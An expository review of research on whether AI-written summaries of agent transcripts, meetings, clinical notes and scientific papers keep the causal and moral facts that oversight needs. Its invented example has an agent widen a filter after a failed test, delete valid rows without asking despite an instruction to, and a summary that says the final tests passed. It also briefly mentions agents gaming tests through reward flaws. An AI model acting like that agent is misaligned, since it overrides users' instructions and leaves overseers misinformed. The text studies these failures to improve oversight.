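# Do AI Summaries Preserve the Causal and Moral Details That Oversight Needs?

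## What an overseer needs from a summary

An *overseer* of an AI system is any person or body that must judge what the system has done and can act on that judgment: the user who set the task, a reviewer inside a company, an outside auditor, an accident investigator or a regulator. Overseers used to read logs, reports and transcripts themselves. Increasingly, they start with a summary that a language model wrote, and they may read nothing else. Even if every sentence in it is true, the summary can leave out why something went wrong, who caused it or which instruction the system ignored.

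### Why overseers read summaries

Overseers use summaries mainly because the full records of what agents do are long. An *agent* is a language model that works in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Its *transcript* is the full record of its messages, its tool calls and the results of those calls. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) calls it a trajectory, as many researchers do. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), as the research lab Transluce pointed out when it released a tool for analysing them.

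Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a far longer run, in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up as a paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens, and a human operator sent 57 messages. Reviewers with the right expertise are scarce, and Pilditch and colleagues argue that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts.

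An overseer who inspects only an agent's final result cannot see the strategies it abandoned, the errors it recovered from or its attempts to game the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch deployed agents' errors from outputs alone. An agent may also reach a right answer for a wrong reason, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how its developers reward it, so *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) holds that users need to review the working as well as the result. A summary is supposed to give them the working at a length they can manage.

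Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that users who delegate a long task stop making each decision and begin supervising, but stay responsible for whether the agent's choices serve their goals. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset may change which population the analysis describes. Even if that choice is reasonable, the user needs to know about it, and the evidence for it may be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

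### Basic terms

The *source* is the full text, log or transcript that a person or model summarizes. A *key fact* is a single checkable statement from the source that a good summary should keep, and an *omission* is a key fact missing from the summary. *Faithfulness* is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, and *completeness* is the share of key facts that the summary keeps.

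A summary can be much more faithful than it is complete. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 language models summarize 1,800 conversations, including meetings, medical consultations and customer-service chats. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.4% on faithfulness, the share of a summary's claims that the source supports, and 81.7% on completeness, the share of key facts that the summary includes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.0% and 70.4%. Newer models have since replaced both. The prompt also asked only for a summary of the conversation, so the models couldn't know what a particular reader wanted. Even so, omission was clearly the larger problem.

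An overseer can't tell from such an average which facts are missing, and some losses are much worse for oversight than others. *Causal structure* is what led to what in the source: triggers, conditions, decisions, effects and their order. *Moral structure* is what someone needs to know to judge conduct: the rules in force, permissions, warnings, refusals, harm, intent and who was responsible. *Plain facts* are those that belong to neither.

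### Two true summaries of one run

In an invented case, a user asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from a company database. The transcript is long, but ten facts cover what happened. Summary A contains the five plain facts, and Summary B contains the other five.

| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| The task was removing duplicates. | A failed test led the agent to widen its filter. (causal) |
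| The agent deleted 412 rows. | The wider filter deleted valid rows. (causal) |
| The run took three hours. | The missing rows forced a restore from backup. (causal) |
| The final tests passed. | The user had said to ask before deleting. (moral) |
| The agent wrote a report file. | The agent did not ask. (moral) |

Every line in both summaries is true, and each keeps five of the ten facts, so neither faithfulness nor a simple count distinguishes them. But a manager who reads Summary A will probably close the ticket, while one who reads Summary B will probably want to take away the agent's permission to delete.

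Summary A's statement that "the final tests passed" is also subtly misleading. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier failure would take it as evidence that the job went well, but a reader who knows that the agent responded to a failed test by widening its filter would ask what the final tests checked. Summary B omits the number of rows the agent deleted. Even the ten facts together don't show how many of the 412 were valid, which anyone weighing the harm would want to know.

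### Why a judgment of conduct needs causes and rules

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give three conditions for fairly holding someone responsible for an outcome. The person's conduct must result from an appropriately autonomous choice, it must be a causal factor in the outcome, and the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Braham and van Hees add that we judge people differently if they knew, could have known or should have known what might follow, though their formal model sets this aside by assuming that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions. For blame, the conduct must also be faulty in some way, and they concede that what counts as faulty is contentious.

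For the deleted records, an overseer needs to know whether the agent caused the loss, whether it could have known, whether it was free to act otherwise, and which rule applied.

The three causal facts answer the question of cause. The agent widened the filter, the wider filter removed valid rows, and their absence forced the restore. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, express this kind of reasoning as a subtraction:

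causal contribution = Pr[harm | the run as it happened] − Pr[harm | the run without that party's decisions]

The second term refers to a counterfactual run that removes or neutralizes the party's relevant decisions and holds other conditions fixed as far as that makes sense. If the original filter matched only true duplicates, the chance of losing valid rows would have been close to zero without the decision to widen the filter, so the contribution of that decision is close to one. Investigators would have to approximate this quantity from execution records or by replaying the run, since Hu and colleagues do not assume that anyone can observe it directly. A reader of Summary A cannot begin to approximate it, because nothing in the summary suggests that there was a second filter.

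The ten facts contain less evidence about what the agent knew. The failed test signaled that something was wrong with the filter, the data or the test itself, but an overseer would have to check the transcript to learn whether the agent looked at the extra rows before deleting them. Hu and colleagues propose an objective standard for knowledge, based on what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have foreseen, so that no party can escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. An overseer who applies that standard needs to know what warnings were available at the time, and warnings are easy to cut from a summary if they had no visible consequences.

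Freedom to do otherwise is simpler, because the user had given the agent an alternative, which was to stop and ask. "Ask before deleting" is a *standing instruction*, a rule that is given during a session and stays in force. An agent can itself lose such a rule when it condenses its history.

The rule also shows which omissions matter, which causal facts alone cannot do. Braham and van Hees discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Helen Beebee in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. If the failure to water it caused the death, then by the same reasoning so did the Queen of England's failure to water it. Braham and van Hees exclude the Queen by modelling the situation with only two people, and they note that this choice already settles whose behaviour is being appraised. The promise makes that choice reasonable. The agent's failure to ask is a similar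 omission. The agent failed to do countless things during those three hours, and only the user's instruction makes this one worth reporting. If a summary says "the agent did not ask" but omits the instruction, the reader cannot tell that the agent breached it.

An agent can also break a rule without causing harm, or cause harm without breaking a rule. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing accidents among groups of machines and AI agents, borrows a four-part structure from negligence law: duty (what the party was obliged to do), breach (where it fell short), causation (whether complying would have changed the outcome) and harm (how much damage followed). If the agent had never asked but had deleted only true duplicates, it would have committed a breach without causing damage. If it had asked and the user had agreed, but the valid rows had been lost anyway, the company would restore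 the same backup even though the agent had broken no instruction.

The actual case lies between these. The agent certainly breached the instruction and caused the damage with its wider filter, but it is less clear that asking the user would have prevented it. A user who saw the list of rows might have recognized a real customer, or might have approved the whole list without reading it. An overseer can see that this question is open only if the summary includes both the causal and the moral facts.

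If software cannot deserve blame, that changes who answers for the loss, but the summary must still meet much the same demands. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* compares such systems to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop and who caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it. If so, the agent fails the condition of autonomous choice, and the inquiry turns to who let it delete rows without a confirmation step and whether its vendor knew that it tends to loosen filters when tests fail. Hu and colleagues trace each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it, and Du and Chen list the operator, the insurer, the regulator and the vendor among those who ask how responsibility divides after an accident. All of these parties need the same facts about causes and rules.

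The overseer may also come under scrutiny. *Don't blame me* (2026) applies the conditions of causation and knowledge to human supervisors. In its experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than participants with one. It recommends that designers give overseers a proper understanding of the situation and a real chance to prevent bad outcomes, and it warns that unclear responsibilities can turn them into scapegoats. A manager who approves a run based on Summary A lacks that understanding, because the summary gives them no way to see what was wrong with the run.

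### Known and unknown questions

A good summary is easier to write when the writer knows what the overseer will ask. If the overseer wants to know whether the agent got permission before deleting something, the writer can search the transcript for deletions and requests to the user, and can safely leave out the running time. A reader can then check the answer against a few places in the transcript.

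After an incident or a change of rules, an organization may want to check stored transcripts against a rule that nobody had in mind when the agents ran. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of checking whether any agent emailed an address the user never mentioned. Rereading every transcript for every new rule is expensive, so they have a model read each transcript once and write a *ledger*, a short factual record of the agent's actions. They don't give this model the rules, and they instruct it to record facts without passing judgment.

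The author of a ledger therefore cannot rely on the division of facts in the table above, because a fact that is plain under one rule can be decisive under another. If the company investigates six months after the run whether its agents have been copying customer data out of the database, "The agent wrote a report file", the least interesting line in Summary A, would give an investigator reason to open the file. Summary B omits that line.

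A summary can record an action but lose its details. In one ledger that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, the model had combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amounts. An auditor could use that line to tell whether the agent bought anything, but not to enforce a spending limit. Any later check that relies on a ledger will also lack the facts it omits, so the researchers advise organizations to keep the original transcripts as well.

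## How missing content in a summary is measured

A reviewer can check a summary for invented content by looking for support in the source for each sentence. This method doesn't work for omissions. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify, even if it was a decision or a condition that changes the source's meaning. The reviewer has to decide what mattered in the source before faulting the summary for an omission. Many automatic measures skip that step and look only at what the summary contains.

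### Shared words and supported claims

The oldest automatic scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, long the standard one, also counts shared short phrases. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, note that such scores correlate poorly with human judgments of factual consistency.

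Overlap scores can be higher for a summary that names the wrong cause than for a correct one. In the duplicate-records case, suppose the reference contains the sentence "The wider filter deleted valid rows." The summary sentence "The original filter deleted valid rows" shares five of the reference's six words but names the wrong step as the cause. "Real customers vanished once the agent loosened its matching" is correct but shares only the word "the". The same problem can arise when models summarize system logs.

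Measures that compare meanings instead of words can still miss changed facts. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content should get similar lists. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) gave a small embedding model 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one altered fact, and a rewrite that kept every fact. Some of the alterations swapped cause and effect or changed the order of events. In 99.58% of cases, the model scored the altered copy as closer to the original than the rewrite was. The test was harsh because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals. After Adeola trained the model on such examples, it still scored the altered copy as closer about 70% of the time. The training also made it penalize any missing information, and its scores for news summaries were then almost unrelated to experts' ratings.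 A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a useful measure must distinguish important omissions from acceptable ones.

Another approach is to split the summary into claims and check each one against the source. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 recent works of fiction. They used GPT-4 to split 130 machine-written summaries into 3,158 claims. They then hired 14 people who had already read the books to judge each claim and quote their evidence. The readers accepted about 91% of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, and about 69% from the weakest.

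Of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 11.2% got a cause or an effect wrong. For example, one summary correctly said that a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend became a suspect, but it gave the meticulousness of the murders as the reason. In the book, he became a suspect because he had abused her. The best automatic checking method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book for each claim and scored only 58.2 out of 100 at identifying the unfaithful ones.

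Kim and colleagues learned what the summaries had left out from a separate box for free comments, because the claim checks did not detect omissions. In the comments, readers complained of missing events, details and themes in every model's summaries.

### Counting key facts

To count omissions, someone must first list the key facts. Two simple formulas then cover both kinds of failure:

faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

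completeness = key facts that the summary keeps ÷ all key facts on the list

Papers often call the second one recall or coverage. In the duplicate-records case, Summaries A and B both score 5 ÷ 5, or 100%, for faithfulness and 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, for completeness. Counting each type of fact separately tells them apart:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completeness, all facts | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
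| Plain facts kept | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Causal facts kept | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Moral facts kept | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Once the key facts are listed, counting how many a summary contains is fairly easy. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three people do each of two tasks on summaries of news, meetings, reports and other texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.79 when deciding whether a summary contained a given key fact, but only 0.58 when deciding whether a sentence in the summary was true to the source. The first task involves comparing two short statements, while the second can require searching the whole document.

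Their results also show that faithfulness is a poor guide to completeness. On English texts, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same for faithfulness, at 87.0% and 86.2%, but Gemma 2 scored only 37.1% for completeness, compared with 54.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Making the list of facts is harder. Min and colleagues studied human-written summaries in each field and noted which kinds of information recurred. For meetings, these were opinions, reports, decisions, proposals and factual information. GPT-4o then extracted candidate facts from each source and discarded those that fitted no category, and three models voted on the rest. Two expert examiners preferred these lists to generic ones in 75% of comparisons. But the categories reflect what summary writers usually include, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same set for every summary in a field, whatever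 its purpose. Someone who missed a meeting mainly wants to know what the group decided, while an investigator may care more about who objected and why the group overruled them. None of the five categories is specifically for reasons.

A list of separate facts can also lose the links between them. A summary might include that a test failed and that the agent widened its filter, but omit that one led to the other. The count captures this loss only if the list includes the link as a separate fact, as the list for the duplicate-records case does with its three causal lines.

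### What survives from a whole book

Summaries lose detail fastest when the source is very long. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested this on 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They cut each novel into 4,000-token chunks, and GPT-4o arranged the key facts of each chunk as a tree, with the central theme at the root, supporting ideas on the branches and specific facts on the leaves. After filtering, the trees contained 22,333 key facts.

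GPT-4o also wrote 814 questions, each about a single chunk. The models under test received the whole book with one question and had to write a summary that answered it. Deng and colleagues scored completeness separately at each level of the tree. They also distinguished analytical facts, which concern meaning and reasoning, from narrative facts, which concern the order of events and what caused them. The ranges below cover six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

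| Level of detail | Analytical facts kept | Narrative facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Root (central theme) | 76.4–90.2% | 77.4–95.2% |
| Branch (supporting idea) | 43.2–54.0% | 42.6–64.0% |
| Leaf (specific fact) | 11.3–26.5% | 15.3–38.3% |

The models kept an even smaller share of specific facts from the middle of the book, up to 10 percentage points lower than from the beginning or end. The length of a summary had almost no correlation with the share of facts it kept.

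Some of this loss is reasonable, because a good answer to a question about a chapter need not mention every detail. Current models are also much stronger than these six. The pattern still matters to anyone who supervises agents, because a summary of a three-hour run might keep the central theme, "remove the duplicates", but omit "ask before deleting", a detail the user may have mentioned once, somewhere in the middle.

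Deng and colleagues also compared an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5, with a version trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version scored 12.8 percentage points higher on faithfulness but 6.9 points lower on the share of key facts it kept. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have missed the drop in key facts.

### Language models as judges

Few organizations can pay people to do all this checking, so they use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge's accuracy depends on the question it is given. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a key fact and a summary and asked whether the summary contained the fact. GPT-4o agreed with experts 98.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for crowd workers.

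Judges do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on AI-written clinical notes, pairing each faulty note with a version without the fault. Guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.792 and 0.944 when something had been added or altered, but between 0.500 and 0.634 when something had been omitted.

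The best judge design included an instruction to consider completeness as well as faithfulness, gave a score instead of a yes or no, and combined eight attempts. It did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568), but how much of the fact remained made a bigger difference. Performance was 0.690 when the fact had vanished completely, 0.607 when a fragment survived, and 0.526 when the note had originally stated the fact twice and lost only part of it. In Summary B, a fragment would survive if the line about the user's instruction were lost but "The agent did not ask" remained. The remaining line hints at a rule, which may make the summary look complete.

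A judge often seems able to tell which of two summaries is more informative, even if it cannot reliably spot a particular missing fact. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models that had written summaries also acted as judges, and they preferred summaries written by people in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Like the human raters, they found the human summaries more informative and more faithful. Several models' summaries matched or beat the human ones on coherence and conciseness, which a reader can assess without the source.

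Agreement with people also varies between judges. In the English part of the study by Min and colleagues, the correlation between judges' and people's scores for completeness ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, and no model was the best judge of everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries too high, and Llama 3.1 scored its own too low.

A human reviewer may not correct such errors. Min and colleagues examined an earlier dataset whose annotators had seen a model's suggested answer before giving their own. When those annotators were wrong, their answer matched the model's suggestion 95.31% of the time. Min and colleagues therefore showed their own annotators arguments for and against the sentence, each written by a different model and checked by a third. Their annotators' labels were 92.83% accurate, compared with 80.07% in the earlier dataset.

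Judges can also be swayed by features unrelated to content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, had five small open models judge pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. With a plain prompt, the models almost never rated a pair as equal. Padding one summary with redundant text, or rewriting it in a more confident tone, raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding is a particular problem when measuring omissions, because a judge may rate a longer summary as more complete.

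Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made the effect slightly larger. The effect nearly disappeared, falling to 2 points or less, when the judges first had to quote evidence for each criterion and could not change that evidence afterwards. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and much larger models might behave differently. Requiring quotations would still be useful to an overseer, because a person can check them.

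### Altering the source

Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary is missing a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary still fits, rather than by asking a judge. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. When the model is given a source followed by a finished summary, software can record the probability the model assigned to each token of the summary. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities, written ℓ below, measures how well the summary fits the source.

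The method has four steps:

1. Choose a fact in the source, such as "ask before deleting".
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative of the same type, such as "delete without asking", and leave everything else alone.
3. Compute ℓ for the same summary with the original source and with the altered one.
4. Subtract the second value from the first.

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

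Summary B contains the line "The user had said to ask before deleting", which contradicts the altered source. The model should assign that line a much lower probability than it did with the original source, which makes Δ large. Summary A does not mention the instruction, so its Δ should be close to zero. A small Δ is therefore evidence of an omission. The method averages Δ over up to three alternative replacements so that the result does not depend on a single choice.

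Karkehabadi and colleagues start with a fact in the source and check whether it left any trace in the summary. Xie and colleagues had earlier worked in the opposite direction, starting with the important words in a summary. They masked the parts of the source related to those words and measured how much less probable the words became. This tested whether the summary drew on its source at all, which is a question about faithfulness.

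The researchers tested COVERAGE-TRACE on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was identical except that it left the fact out or made it vague, for instance by changing "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "a large share". They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher omission score to a random summary without the fact than to a random one with it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

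Two controls suggest that the result depends on the chosen fact. Scores for a simpler version of the method, with one replacement per fact, fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.533–0.553 when the researchers shuffled the alterations so that each summary was paired with one meant for another example. Deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so inventing alternatives may not always be worth the effort.

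The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to wording. When the researchers changed "simple" to "straightforward" in one source, which should make no difference, the method ranked the two summaries in the wrong order. After they subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. A good part of the original score therefore seems to come from words that the summary shares with its source.

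The method also did best on quantities, the facts that matter least for judging conduct. With one replacement per fact, it scored 0.888 on quantities, 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions. Each group had only 20 to 24 examples, so the differences are uncertain. The 12 examples about time, cause and comparison were too few and too varied to score separately.

COVERAGE-TRACE requires access to a model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. But the scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary, so a company could run an open model instead. Length is a bigger obstacle for checking agents, because the tests used at most 3,500 characters of each source, a tiny fraction of a long transcript. The user must also choose which facts to check, so the method can't detect omissions the user didn't think to look for.

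### Comparing a summary's make-up with its source

In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) studied what summaries tend to lose, using 20 language models' summaries of 2,500 real calls to customer-service centres. Their framework, BlindSpot, covers 15 dimensions of each call, including who spoke, what the employee did, how urgent the request was and the order of events.

For most dimensions, GPT-4o puts labels on every turn of the conversation and on every separate statement in the summary. Its labels were 93.7% accurate when the researchers compared them with human ones. BlindSpot then calculates two numbers for each dimension. The fidelity gap measures how far the mix of labels has shifted:

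fidelity gap = ½ × Σ |share of label in transcript − share of label in summary|

Coverage is the percentage of the labels in the transcript that appear at least once in the summary. Suppose a call is 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, while its summary is 40% neutral, 60% negative and 0% positive. Coverage is two labels out of three, or 67%. The gap between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.3. A reader of the summary would think the call had gone worse than it did, even if every statement in the summary were true.

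The 20 models kept the broad outline well. On average, they covered 98% of the labels for who was speaking and 98% of those for position in the call, but only 67% of those for what the employee did and 54% of those for types of specific detail, such as case numbers and product names. They also gave too much space to the early part of the call and to negative sentiment, and too little to the employee's directives and attempts to build rapport.

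These percentages probably understate the loss of individual facts. If a caller gives five reference numbers and the summary includes one, BlindSpot counts that type of detail as covered. A supervisor checking whether an employee read out every required warning would need to count each warning separately.

The order of events had by far the largest fidelity gap, averaging 0.729. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models often rearrange events in ways that obscure cause and effect. If a summary puts a customer's anger after the employee's proposed solution, the solution appears to have caused the anger. The order gap is not directly comparable with the others, because BlindSpot measures order against an ideal label instead of the labels in the transcript. A summary that groups events by topic could also score badly even if it states every cause correctly.

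Ordinary quality scores did not reveal these problems. An LLM judge gave the summaries from Amazon's Nova Pro an average of 4.85 out of 5, although their gap for the order of events was 0.749. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then warned nine of the models, in a new prompt, about the losses they had found. Average coverage rose by 3.59 percentage points but the judge's average score fell by 0.28 points, so a company that chose its prompts by the judge's score would have rejected the new one.

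### Severity and who decides it

BlindSpot treats every label within a dimension alike, and a simple count of key facts does the same. An alternative is to give each fact a weight that reflects how much harm its loss could do:

weighted completeness = total weight of the key facts kept ÷ total weight of all key facts

If each plain fact in the duplicate-records case has a weight of 1 and each causal or moral fact a weight of 3, the ten facts add up to 20. Summary A keeps 5 of the 20, or 25%, and Summary B keeps 15, or 75%. An investigator who suspects that agents are copying customer data might instead give "The agent wrote a report file" a weight of 10 and every other fact a weight of 1. The total is then 19, and Summary A scores 74% while Summary B scores 26%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which summary scores higher.

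Medical researchers have gone furthest in grading omissions by severity. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. Physicians who tried the tool assessed 356 drafts from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real content that the tool had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

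Most of the 64 drafts with omissions had minor ones. The physicians rated 28 of them at 1, 17 at 2, 12 at 3, four at 4 and three at 5. One draft, rated 1, didn't mention that a patient took supplements. Another, rated 4, left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and a third, rated 5, left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Serious omissions therefore affected 2% of all the drafts, which a simple count of omissions would not have shown.

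Adding the ratings together can hide a severe omission. Taylor and colleagues scored each draft out of one point on each of four kinds of error (the fourth was bias against vulnerable groups), deducting 0.2 points for every step of severity. A draft whose only error was an omission of the highest severity would lose one point and score 3 out of 4. An overseer would do better to look at the most severe omission than at the total.

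In a larger study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians annotate individual sentences in AI-written medical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they examined 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. These per-sentence rates look much lower than the figures from Taylor and colleagues, but a note contains many sentences, so a small rate can still affect a large share of notes.

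The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues had also been in the room, usually only a few hours earlier, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered. Most people who review an agent's work from a summary have no such memory. Taylor and colleagues still describe the physicians' ratings as subjective and recommend that each institution calibrate its own.

Experts who assess the same omissions often disagree. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that lists possible omissions from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the system's ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. A score based on one clinician's judgments could therefore differ considerably from one based on the other's.

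Another possible standard is common practice. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. The auditors then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the AI, which the auditors took as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. That may well be right for routine discharge notes, but the standard would be risky for incident reviews, because staff may routinely leave out the near misses and ignored warnings that an investigator most needs to see.

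## Summaries of research: lost qualifications and added advice

Scientists usually qualify their conclusions by stating whom they studied, for how long and how certain they are. A summary can easily drop these qualifications, which makes the claims broader. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models do this. They tested ten models on 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The older models summarized all 200, and the newer ones only the medical half. Three of the models also summarized 100 full articles about clinical studies that experts had already summarized in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. In total, the models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles.

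Two researchers checked the conclusions in the originals and the summaries for three features: statements about a whole category of people or things, statements in the present tense, and recommendations. They coded a text as "generalized" if it had at least one of these and as "restricted" if it had none. A third researcher, who didn't know where each summary came from, coded 100 texts. Agreement, corrected for chance, was high, between 0.79 and 0.95 out of 1.

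### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee give examples of each shift:

| Shift | Original | Machine-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a studied group to people in general | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
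| From a finding to a recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | The communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

A summary can lose a lot through small changes in wording. One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index. Most of it might well pass a faithfulness check, because the drug did work in the trial.

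When a summary turns "the treatment worked in these patients" into "doctors should use the treatment," it implies that someone has weighed the treatment's benefits against its risks, its cost and the alternatives. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that researchers may have held back from giving advice because their evidence was too weak to support it. If a model adds the advice anyway, readers will probably attribute it to the researchers, and a doctor who ignores it may wrongly seem to have gone against expert guidance.

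The same thing could happen in the duplicate-records case. "The wider filter deleted valid rows" is a causal fact about one run. If a summary turned that into the rule "agents should never widen a filter", a reviewer might later fault another agent for breaking one that nobody at the company had adopted.

This shift was much rarer than the other two, at least in older models. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a statement about a whole category in 51 of its 200 summaries, the present tense in 41, and a recommendation in five. It removed recommendations from seven, and the other three older models also removed advice more often than they added it. Removal matters to an overseer too, because the lost advice may have been a precaution. Peters and Chin-Yee give no such breakdown for the newer models.

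### Rates by model and the effect of asking for accuracy

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
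| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because a model learns to give confident, widely applicable answers if the people who rate its answers prefer them.

Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to "ironic rebound" in people, where trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. They present the idea as untested, and their own data give some reason to doubt it. Another prompt, which asked the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, didn't mention inaccuracy. It made no significant difference across all the models, but DeepSeek's count rose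 from 46 to 68 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 75.

Length might be part of the explanation. A summary counts as "generalized" if it contains even one generalized statement, so a prompt that encourages longer summaries could raise the number of generalized summaries without making any single sentence broader. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical models did not control for length.

### When a broader claim is an error

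Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the original text without judging whether the broader claims were true, and they accept that some generalizations are justified and useful. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A patient who asks about a trial wants to know what the result means now, and "the drug lowers blood sugar" may be a fair answer if the evidence is strong.

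The coding also counts a change of tense as heavily as a new recommendation, so writing conventions affect the results. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion: 20 of the 100 from medical journals and 88 of the 100 from general science journals. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 generalized conclusions to the medical set and only three to the general science set. Much of the measured effect therefore comes from models dropping the past tense and narrow wording that medical journals prefer. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, where a proven result may need no hedging.

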